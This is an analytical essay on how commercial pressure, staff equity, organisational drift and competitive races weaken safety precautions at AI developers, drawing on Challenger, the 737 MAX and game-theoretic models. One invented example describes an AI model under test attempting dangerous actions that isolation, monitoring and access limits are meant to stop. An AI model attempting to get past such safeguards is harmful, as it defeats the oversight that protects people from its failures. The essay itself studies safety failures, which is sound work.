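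Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving over concerns that OpenAI's leadership put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Their departure left OpenAI with fewer people worried about safety and concentrated them at a new company, which became one of its leading rivals. Whether this made the industry as a whole safer depends on how much the rivalry affects safety.

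Rapid hiring can change a company even if few people leave in protest. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny. When most staff are that new, they learn what is normal from colleagues who are also new.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This counts against a simple account in which worried staff leave and untroubled staff are promoted. Nolan reports that Marks was speaking for himself, and his claim is an informed impression rather than a measurement. It is also compatible with the 50-hour example, because senior staff may care the most and also have the strongest reasons to ship.

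### Staff who own part of the company

Staff at AI developers receive a large part of their pay as shares. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its staff held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued these holdings at close to $250 billion at the listing price of $83. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put their average stake at more than $40 million, although early employees own far more than recent ones.

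Shares affect staff differently from a bonus for meeting a launch date. One engineer among 5,300 can hardly move the share price by skipping a test, so owning shares should have little effect on that engineer's daily work. Shares could matter much more when staff discuss whether the whole company should pause. If a pause lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $40 million in shares would lose $2 million on paper. Executives face that trade-off directly because their decisions move the share price.

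Shares also give their owners a reason to avoid accidents that would hurt the company. Options can encourage gambling, because the holder gains if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. But when the share price is $83, options to buy at $2.91 gain and lose value almost like ordinary shares. The remaining problem is that the share price would leave out most of the harm to people outside the company.

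Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then, their wealth depends on the share price. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and some staff also plan large donations. Planning to give the money away weakens the selfish reason to want a high share price but not the charitable one. Someone who intends to spend the money on fighting extreme poverty could see a costly delay as a loss to the poor.

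Anthropic appears to have thought about the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported in August that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. It also said that chief executive Dario Amodei had reportedly expressed concern that AI workers were putting money before the mission. The interview question may discourage people who care only about money, but it is a weak test because any well-prepared candidate can guess the answer the company wants.

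Staff also have a limited say in who controls the company. Anthropic's registration statement describes a trust that can appoint most of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The company planned to give its employees a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the wealth of those who could overrule the trust depends on the share price. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Amodei promised after the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business pressure or speed up training and release until it was confident enough in the models' safety. The company has been public for only a few weeks, which is too short to test that promise.

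### Why safety researchers left

Some people who have resigned since 2024 describe something close to the multitask problem. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

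Robinson's account deserves some weight because writing those reports put him close to the decisions. But he complains about pace in general and doesn't name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken before a particular launch and did not.

Others were more worried about competition between companies. Steven Adler, whose departure Fortune (2025) covered, called the race to build artificial general intelligence a risky gamble. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention, had worked at both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe they have to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. In the terms of the 50-hour example, he was describing too little concern at OpenAI and, at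 Anthropic, plenty of concern but stronger reasons to keep going. Nolan reports that Marks also named commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons companies continue.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it would label the advertisements and they would not influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig expected the company's need for revenue to weaken those promises over time, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic and left the same month, wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He seems to be describing the gap between intention and behaviour, but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

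People who resign and publish their reasons are not a random sample of staff, because contented staff rarely write essays saying so and some unhappy staff leave quietly. Those who stay are not neutral witnesses either, since many own shares in the company they would be criticising. In the same week that Sharma and Hitzig left, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at these companies remained optimistic that they could steer the technology without damaging society.

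Resigning can sometimes achieve what an internal objection did not. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after Coxon announced the resignation, and reports that chief executives of frontier developers also called for a slowdown. But someone who resigns can no longer question the next launch from inside the company.

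### What staff expect their executives to do

By November 2026 the doubts had spread well beyond those who resigned. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's impression that senior staff worry most, unless the executives are an exception or worry without showing it.

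Mills's sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was for the companies to use their strongest models only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. For example, the spokesperson said, it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

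Anonymity lets people describe disagreements that could get them fired, but it also keeps readers from checking how senior the sources are, how many made each claim, or whether they work on the models in question. Nor can readers infer from two dozen people, some of them outside the companies, what share of several thousand employees holds these views.

The fear about profit that Mills's sources expressed is also mostly a prediction about what executives will choose, whereas the companies pointed to delays they have already accepted or might accept. Both could be right, because a company that will wait a few weeks for better security may still refuse to give up a year of revenue.

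## How does an organisation drift without anyone deciding to?

A company can become less safe even if its executives never choose profit over safety, as the employees who spoke to Mills feared they would. If the manager's unmonitored test runs go well, the next launch may begin with the same runs unmonitored, and a new manager who has never seen full monitoring may leave out a few more. Each manager makes only a small change to what already seems normal.

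### A limit that nobody can see

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within three limits. An organisation that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and one that crosses the third loses control of the hazard and can have an accident. Within these limits, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

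Two steady pressures push this movement towards the accident limit. Managers ask for cheaper and faster work, which makes bankruptcy less likely, and staff look for easier ways of doing things, which makes their work less exhausting. Nothing automatically pushes work back from the limit. A safety campaign can do so, but Rasmussen expected the effect to last only as long as the campaign.

People know roughly where the first two limits are, because overspending appears in the accounts and overworked staff complain. They may have no idea how close they are to the third. One reason is that hazardous industries use several layers of protection, so removing one has no immediate visible effect. How much risk one team can safely take then depends on what other teams have done to their own layers.

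An invented example shows how large the hidden change can be. Suppose an AI model under test tries something dangerous 20 times a year. An isolated test environment, a monitor and a limit on access each independently stop nine in ten attempts.

| Layers still working | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a year without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 82% |
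| One | 1 in 10 | 12% |

The team that drops the first layer makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but will probably see nothing go wrong that year. A second team, which still believes all three layers are working, may then drop another to save time.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments and companies had added heavy equipment, let too many passengers on board, accepted overloaded trucks, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money in one part of the operation, and none could easily see how the changes combined.

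Rasmussen also pointed out that practically nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why public employees can hold a kind of strike by following them exactly. Even operators of nuclear power plants modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. After an accident, investigators can easily find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen argued that blaming that person explains little, because something else would probably have set off the accident later.

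The model has no quantities, so it cannot predict how fast an organisation will drift or when an accident will happen. It also does not explain why experienced people fail to notice that they are taking more risk.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for an answer in the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because no disaster has followed. Vaughan's 1996 book popularised the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

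Each shuttle had two booster rockets made of stacked steel sections. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints, with a second ring in each joint as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors discovered that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one of them. More damage followed on later flights. NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable, and the managers never called for grounding the shuttle while the problem was being solved.

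Tests made the damage look acceptable. Thiokol found that a ring would still seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, so Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, could tell the Commission that the worst damage in these joints had left a safety factor of about two and a half. An investigator replied that earlier reviews had relied on a much smaller margin. The predicted worst case was then 0.090 inches, and NASA knew only that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing. Both calculations measured how close the damage was to making a ring fail, but the original design allowed for no damage, and by that standard there had been no margin since 1981.

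Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argued that the crucial decision was the first one, because it gave every later decision a precedent. Each step seemed correct and unremarkable to the people who took it. They did receive warnings, but the warnings looked different at the time:

- Some were mixed. Engineers would find a cause of damage and correct it, and several flights would then come back undamaged.
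- Some were weak. A launch in January 1985 followed three freezing nights and caused severe damage, but nobody expected Florida to be that cold again.
- Some had become routine. By mid-1985 there was damage on every flight, but engineers had predicted it, because a new way of pressing the rings into position made damage more likely. The damage therefore reassured them that they understood the joint.

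Some of the people who approved launches never heard the warnings. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to a backup ring. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the two senior managers above him in the shuttle programme knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, though engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, why he would close an unsolved problem, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that NASA's tracking system then mistakenly listed the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open issue in Challenger's readiness review.

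Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the joint. He told the Commission that he had voiced this concern, but "not to the right people".

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and they had let soot through. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. When somebody asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with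 earlier flights.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers reversed the recommendation.

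Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove it. Lund did not notice the reversal until several days later.

The evidence was too thin to prove that the launch was either safe or dangerous, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that even with perfect foresight, nobody could have proved that the cold would make all the joints fail, because five of them held the next morning. The manager with the monitor could reverse the burden of proof just as easily, by asking colleagues to show that unmonitored runs are dangerous instead of asking the team to show that they are safe.

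The engineers also had better evidence than they used. The managers looked only at the seven flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Among all the flights, the four at 63°F or below all had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. This comparison slightly overstates the engineers' case, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but it would still have given them some of the numbers NASA was asking for.

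### A mistake or a gamble?

Vaughan came to believe that the Challenger launch was "a mistake, not misconduct". She had at first assumed, like most people after the disaster, that NASA's managers had known the launch was dangerous and had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In the National Archives, she found that the Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves for years recommended flying with damaged O-rings. Some engineers had favoured the launch, but the Commission did not call them to testify. All but two of the engineers agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. If the managers had thought the cold was deadly, they could have waited for the afternoon, when the forecast was 40°F to 50°F.

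Vaughan still thinks the schedule had a tremendous influence, though nobody had to give an order. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline for the call, so that NASA could cancel before its ground crew began filling the fuel tank. They prepared their charts in such a hurry that nobody checked them together, and some came from earlier presentations that had argued for launching. The people on the call were in three places and could not see one another. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah did not know that a senior NASA manager had been listing the people to call if the launch was off.

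This is good evidence against a simple story of reckless managers, but it does not clear them entirely. The temperature would still have been below Thiokol's limit that afternoon, so waiting until then would not have settled the dispute. Lund's account of an unnoticed reversal is plausible, but he had an obvious reason to prefer it to admitting he had known the risk. Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the years before the launch, when engineers and managers agreed on each step. The night before the launch, people who knew the joint well clearly said they were worried, and managers asked for proof that nobody could have supplied. The records can't show how much doubt the managers felt, so we can't tell from them whether the managers were gambling.

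A larger fine may change the mind of a manager who knows about a danger and is weighing it against the schedule, but it will have little effect on one who sincerely believes there is no danger and so doesn't expect to be fined.

### When a manufacturer checks its own work

An outside inspector who has not got used to a problem should be able to notice it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how outside inspection can weaken. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying it was faster and cheaper, and if regulators accepted the result as a variant of the existing aircraft, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

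The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. At first the software was supposed to act only rarely. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft, and both crashed before their pilots could override it.

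The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. This arrangement made some sense because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, and the two organisations had worked together for decades with generally good results. But Barkett and colleagues argue that trust had replaced independent checks. Congressional investigators found that when the agency's own engineers raised concerns about the process, its managers overruled them.

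Past success misled people at Boeing much as it did at NASA. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the software's record on the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence that it would work on the 737 MAX. The two versions of the software differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots.

The 737 MAX is weaker evidence for innocent drift than Challenger. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities, and Barkett and colleagues themselves say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks. Overriding a known concern is closer to a gamble than to the gradual change of belief Vaughan described. Self-certification is dangerous either way because it removes the person most likely to object.

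### A cut that looks like a success

Drift can also start with a decision that appears to work. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied more than a dozen attempts to improve how companies worked, in industries from oil to telecommunications. They noticed that managers who need more output can get it at once by taking time away from maintenance, training and improvement. Neglected machines and procedures don't deteriorate immediately, so the extra output lasts for a while. When output falls, managers take away even more of the time that would have prevented the fall. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

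In an invented example, a team at an AI developer has 100 staff hours each quarter. It spends 80 on shipping and 20 on maintaining its safeguards and tools, such as test environments, monitors and documentation. The safeguards and tools start with a condition score of 100, which decays by 10% a quarter, and each hour of maintenance restores half a point. Twenty hours are therefore just enough to keep the score at 100. Output equals the hours spent on shipping times the condition score, divided by 100. The manager then moves 10 hours from maintenance to shipping.

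| Quarter | Condition of safeguards and tools | Output | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 80 | |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | +12.5% |
| 2 | 95 | 85.5 | +6.9% |
| 3 | 90.5 | 81.5 | +1.8% |
| 4 | 86.5 | 77.8 | −2.7% |
| In the end | 50 | 45 | −44% |

The first three quarterly reports show higher output than before the cut, so the manager gets credit each time. Total output since the cut stays above what the team would have produced at its old rate until the seventh quarter, and by then someone else may be in charge.

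The fourth report is the first to look bad, and the easiest response is another cut. If the manager moves the last 10 hours of upkeep to shipping, output rises to 82.8 in the fifth quarter, which is higher than before the first cut. It then drops to 74.5 and keeps falling towards zero. If the manager instead restores the original 20 hours, output immediately falls to 66.2. For three quarters, the team produces less than it would have if the manager had left the first cut in place, and only then does it produce more. A manager who judges decisions by the next report will make the wrong choice each time.

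Managers can also misread why output rose. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who pressures staff and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work a week from each. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped upkeep. The manager sees only the total, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure on effort threefold. Staff have reasons not to correct this. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid known defects and hoped a colleague would have to admit to one first. Companies also tended to promote people who rescued troubled projects over those who had prevented the trouble.

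The best evidence for the trap comes from plants that got out of it. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran less of the time. Plants that then joined a programme to shift effort from repairs to planned maintenance cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not join. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme, and safety incidents later fell to a quarter of their earlier level. Well-run plants may have been the most likely to take part, which would exaggerate the benefit, but costs at Lima rose at first, as Repenning and Sterman's model predicts.

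Neglect of precautions against rare accidents could be harder to notice than neglect of Du Pont's pumps. A broken pump stops production, so a chemical company that neglects maintenance eventually notices. A neglected test environment may similarly slow an AI team down, but a monitor that only guards against a rare disaster could stop working without reducing output.

### Are AI developers drifting?

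Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now at work in AI companies: production pressure (the push to deliver sooner and cheaper), false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They draw on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small faults informally. Their evidence is much stronger for some of the mechanisms than for others.

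AI developers plainly work under production pressure. Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof has reversed at AI companies as it did at NASA. As evidence they cite mostly theoretical work on AI races, some of it older than ChatGPT. Their claim rests on analogy, because they have no record of a launch meeting and no testimony like Lund's.

A clean record is some evidence of safety, since a safe technology is more likely to have one than a dangerous technology, but the evidence is often weaker than it feels. Barkett and colleagues go too far when they write that it is invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The shuttle had come back from all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1% per flight, 24 flights in a row would be safe 79% of the time, and if it were 4%, they would still be safe 38% of the time.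 So the shuttle's record did little to distinguish between those two risks, and even less to show what would happen in freezing weather. AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Barkett and colleagues point to the Hugging Face incident, in which a safeguard failed. The incident does not show that staff had made the mistake of trusting the safeguard because earlier tests had gone well.

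Structural secrecy means that the way a company divides up its work keeps safety information from the people who make decisions. NASA's unreported waivers are a clear example. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely on the resignations of safety researchers such as Jan Leike as evidence. But Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, which doesn't show that safety information failed to reach executives. Executives can hear a warning and disagree with it, and that problem requires a different remedy.

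Their evidence on oversight is the strongest. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, carry out most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough, which puts them in a position much like Boeing's. But the FAA had the authority to inspect Boeing's work and gave much of that authority away, while AI developers mostly started without an inspector, so "erosion" is the wrong word for their case.

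Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They write that AI companies fit the pattern but that "consistency is not proof", and that AI researchers are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. Vaughan's idea is also hard to apply to such a young industry. NASA had a design standard, so anyone could later see how far it had departed from it, but AI developers have few settled standards, so it is hard to say what counts as a deviation.

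### Would careful companies look any different?

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators had done so because the cases ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift leads to failure. The cases also cannot show whether drift makes disaster more likely. If four in five organisations relax some precaution every year, then about four in five disasters will follow a relaxed precaution even if relaxing it makes no difference. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare accident rates between organisations that drifted and organisations that did not. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in industries from rail to healthcare, but those studies were designed to apply Vaughan's idea, so it is not surprising that they found examples.

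Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer too. Anyone who knows that an O-ring destroyed Challenger can follow the decisions about O-rings back to 1981. But NASA's staff had to prepare 60 million components for each launch, and they regularly accepted faults in other parts that never caused a disaster. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing events in order, using only what people knew at the time, but still studied the part that failed. A fairer test would be to take all the faults that NASA accepted in 1984 and see whether anyone could have picked out the dangerous one without knowing what happened next.

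A prediction would be more persuasive. Vaughan came close to making one in 1997, when she warned that NASA had left many of the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster untouched. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. That is some evidence for the theory, but she did not say what would fail or when, and spaceflight was always dangerous.

Other researchers have instead studied organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded deck. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without first asking a superior. If these crews can work safely at that speed, pressure does not make drift inevitable. But the researchers picked organisations with good records, just as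 Barkett and colleagues picked disasters. Carriers also don't have to attract investors or release products before rivals, as AI companies do.

The hardest problem is that dropping a precaution is sometimes right. Engineers working with a new technology have to guess which precautions it needs, and some guesses will be wrong. A company that never relaxed a rule would waste time and money on risks that turn out to be negligible, leaving less for serious ones. From outside, sound learning and normalisation can look the same, because in both cases people say experience has shown that a rule is stricter than necessary.

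NASA's history suggests one way to tell learning from drift. Flights without damage seemed to show that the repairs had worked, and flights with the predicted damage seemed to show that engineers understood the shuttle's booster joint. If both results count in favour of flying, nobody can learn from a flight whether flying is safe. People who are learning can say beforehand which result would make them restore the precaution.

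Barkett and colleagues propose a test for whether a developer is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, changes to its safety framework should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, the rules should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow events such as a rival's launch. Outsiders could check this against the published versions of each framework. The results might still be ambiguous, because a rival's launch often provides new safety information, and a company that loosens a rule for commercial reasons can usually give a safety reason when it announces the change.

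## How much of the pressure comes from rivals?

High costs, badly chosen rewards and drift could weaken precautions even at a company with no competitors. A rival adds to the pressure because it may launch first while the company spends a week on a precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. One company can do little alone if rivals cause most of the pressure, but blaming them for all of it is an excuse if they cause only some.

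### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A disaster in this model is equally bad for every team, including the one that causes it, so no team can gain by leaving others to bear the harm. The teams cut back on safety all the same. The race works like this:

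- Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*. Chance determines it, and every value is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c − s* wins and builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The precautions of the losing teams make no difference.
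- A team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while teams can differ in capability by as much as *μ*. A team that drops every precaution can therefore make up at most a tenth of the largest possible capability gap if *μ* is 10, and at most half if *μ* is 2.

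Suppose five teams compete with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a one in five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. When safety is 0.4, winning is worth 0.4 more than losing, so the cut gains the team 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. It also makes a disaster one point more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. The gain and loss are equal, so no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. This is a Nash equilibrium, with a 60% risk of disaster.

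With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s = μ ÷ (e × n)*, up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose is unlikely to suffer the results of its own recklessness. Safety also rises as enmity falls. In the example, lowering *e* to 0.5 would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If it took many precautions with only a small lead, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions and would prefer that to losing. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity.

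| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *μ* = 10 | Five teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. They can lower it when capability matters much more than skipping precautions in deciding who wins (a high *μ*) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But when enmity between teams is low, a race in which every team's capability is known to all can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

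Frontier developers know much about each other's capabilities because they publish test scores and sell access to their models. Their leads are also short. In 2026, Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If precautions take weeks and leads last months, precautions can decide who comes first, as they can when *μ* is low.

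Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, though, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes one race with one prize, whereas real developers release several AI systems a year and the company in second place still has customers.

The model leaves out a motive that could make matters worse, the belief Coxon described at Anthropic that no rival would be as responsible. All teams in the model have the same enmity and follow the same rule for choosing safety, so none has reason to think itself inherently more careful. A team that did think so would want to win even without enmity, and might give up some safety to do it. If every team believed this about the others, they would all rush, because each would think its own victory was the safest outcome.

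### When would rivals be careful together?

The teams in this race choose separately. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help competing companies to keep up their precautions together. They identified five conditions that make it more likely:

- each company expects the others to be careful;
- all of them gain a lot if all are careful;
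- a company loses little if it turns out to be the only careful one;
- a company gains little by being the only careless one;
- all of them suffer if all are careless.

An invented example shows how these conditions depend on each other. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and its rival gets 12. A company that believes its rival will be careful with probability *p* can expect 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from being careful and 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from being careless. The expected result of being careless is higher by 2 whatever *p* is, so trusting its rival more does not by itself give the company a reason to be careful.

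Now suppose that customers or courts punish carelessness, so a company that is careless while its rival is careful gets 8 instead of 12. The best choice now depends on how much the company trusts its rival. Being careful is better if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If a company that is careful while its rival is careless also gets 3 instead of 2, it needs to see only a better than one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful.

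Armstrong and colleagues showed that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. But to trust a rival, a company needs to know what precautions that rival takes. Test scores show capability, while monitoring and decisions to delay mostly happen out of sight, so companies may know too little about each other to cooperate even when they know enough to race.

### A race for a prize of two pounds

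There is little direct evidence on how people behave in a race like this. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed the decisions of 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

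At the end of the game, only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn, on average, if both players stuck to one kind of move throughout.

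| Your moves and your rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| You unsafe, your rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| You safe, your rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, playing unsafe was better whatever the rival did. In the other two groups, always playing safe was better than always playing unsafe if the rival played safe, but worse if the rival played unsafe. Players who could trust each other to play safe would both have done well.

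Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which made cheating much more tempting. A player who made one unsafe move in a nine-round game would beat a rival who always played safe. Even in the 90% group, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10%, and their expected earnings would be about 99 units instead of 59.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time.

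The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. The difference is hard to interpret because about 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The effect of the maximum risk was not statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

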